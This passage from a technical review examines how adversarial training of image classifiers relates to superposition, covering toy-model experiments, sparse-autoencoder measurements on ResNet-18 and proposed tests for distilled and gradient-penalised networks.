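The amount of superposition does not determine robustness by itself. Many of the robust models were less vulnerable than their superposition would predict, and vulnerability dropped temporarily when models began to arrange features in opposite pairs. The two-neuron example also shows that the arrangement matters. If an attacker can change every feature by ε, three evenly spaced features let the attacker shift a reading by up to 2ε. Four features in two opposite pairs also allow a shift of 2ε, whereas five evenly spaced features allow 3.24ε. (The attacks on the toy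 models had an ℓ2 budget, for which the shift grows steadily from three features to five, so this calculation does not explain the drop itself.)

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to ask which features disappear. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at four levels of sparsity. To test whether the dropped features were the non-robust ones, Elimadi built a dataset that multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The robust model dropped exactly the 70 small features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

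The experiment's design makes this outcome almost inevitable. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, or about 1 or more with these settings. A small feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or imitate it. Dropping the feature adds at most 0.04 to the squared error and removes one path from the attack to the hidden layer. The experiment clearly shows how adversarial training can reduce superposition, but real features may not divide so neatly into two groups.

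Elimadi also argues that the robust models drop the features that interfere most, but the evidence for this is weaker. A feature counts as dropped when its vector is shorter than 0.01. The interference calculation rescales the vectors first, so it depends on their directions, and the direction of such a short vector may be little more than a remnant of training. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from a range where robust models consistently dropped more features, so the results do not show how general the effect is, even in the toy model.

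### Superposition in image classifiers

In a real network, nobody knows the true list of features, so superposition is much harder to measure. Researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few of them for each input.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Whether the autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, they reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that these networks have less superposition, since overlapping features are harder to reconstruct from a few directions.

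Autoencoders may also have lower error on robust networks because those networks represent less information, whether or not their features overlap. Suppose that two networks each have 512 neurons in a layer, and that one represents 100 features there and the other 50. Neither needs superposition. If the second network also has fewer features active on each image, an autoencoder limited to eight directions will rebuild its activations more accurately.

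Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average, compared with 351 for images attacked with PGD and 128 for those attacked with FGSM. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks exploit interference between many features, but the FGSM result suggests that not every attack does so to the same extent, at least in that stage.

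Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They count features by how evenly the autoencoder's total activation is spread among its directions. If direction i accounts for a share p_i of the total, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i·log p_i)

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features (F = 4). If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is 2.56. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

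Bereska and colleagues then trained simple fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s with PGD, varying the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The direction of the effect depended on both:

- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training up to doubled the number of effective features when there were two classes. With all ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%.
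- Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features at every number of classes tested, whereas those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper layers gained many. Narrower versions of the network gained fewer.

They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to give up some features. The results on filters are consistent with this. On CIFAR, robust networks had more varied filters than ordinary ones, especially in the deepest layers, while on ImageNet the two kinds hardly differed.

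This interpretation also reconciles the study with the earlier one. Gorton and Lewis used a toy model with five times as many features as neurons, and a fairly small network on a task with 1,000 classes. Capacity was scarce in both cases, so Bereska and colleagues would predict a loss of features. But the two studies also measured superposition differently, so applying both measures to the same networks would be a better test.

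A network can therefore become more robust without a fall in superposition. Interference between features can still be one cause of vulnerability, because a network could add features while arranging them all to interfere less under attack. The number of effective features does not measure how features are arranged. As Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network and see how its robustness changes, so the causal evidence comes from toy models and networks with artificially narrow layers.

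### What remains unmeasured for distilled and penalised networks

Some of these findings probably apply to every robust network, however it was trained. If the loss rose steeply in one direction throughout the budget, an attack in that direction would usually succeed. Robustness therefore nearly implies small input gradients and similar outputs on clean and attacked images, so a robust student should have both. The gradient-penalised Swin-B confirms this for gradients.

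Equally robust networks can differ in their filters, invariances and number of features. Adversarial training and MART led to different invariances at similar accuracy, and PGD training increased the number of features in some networks and reduced it in others. The work on shared invariances and superposition described here did not include distilled students or networks trained with a gradient penalty, so its results may not apply to them.

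Distillation might lead a small student to represent fewer features than a PGD-trained network of the same size. Hard labels push a small network to memorise images that it cannot learn robustly, which may require extra features. A teacher that is uncertain about those images puts little pressure on the student to memorise them. None of the studies above tests this prediction.

A direct test would be to train one architecture on the same images with PGD, a gradient penalty and distillation, choose checkpoints with similar robust accuracy, and apply STIR and a sparse autoencoder to each. ARD and RSLAD would be the most informative distillation methods because they match only the teacher's outputs. ARDIR also trains the student to match the teacher's hidden activations, and IGDM trains it to match the teacher's input gradients, so finding those similarities in their students would reveal little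 beyond the direct effect of the loss. Each method would also need several runs, since even two ordinary networks that differed only in their random starting weights shared few invariances.
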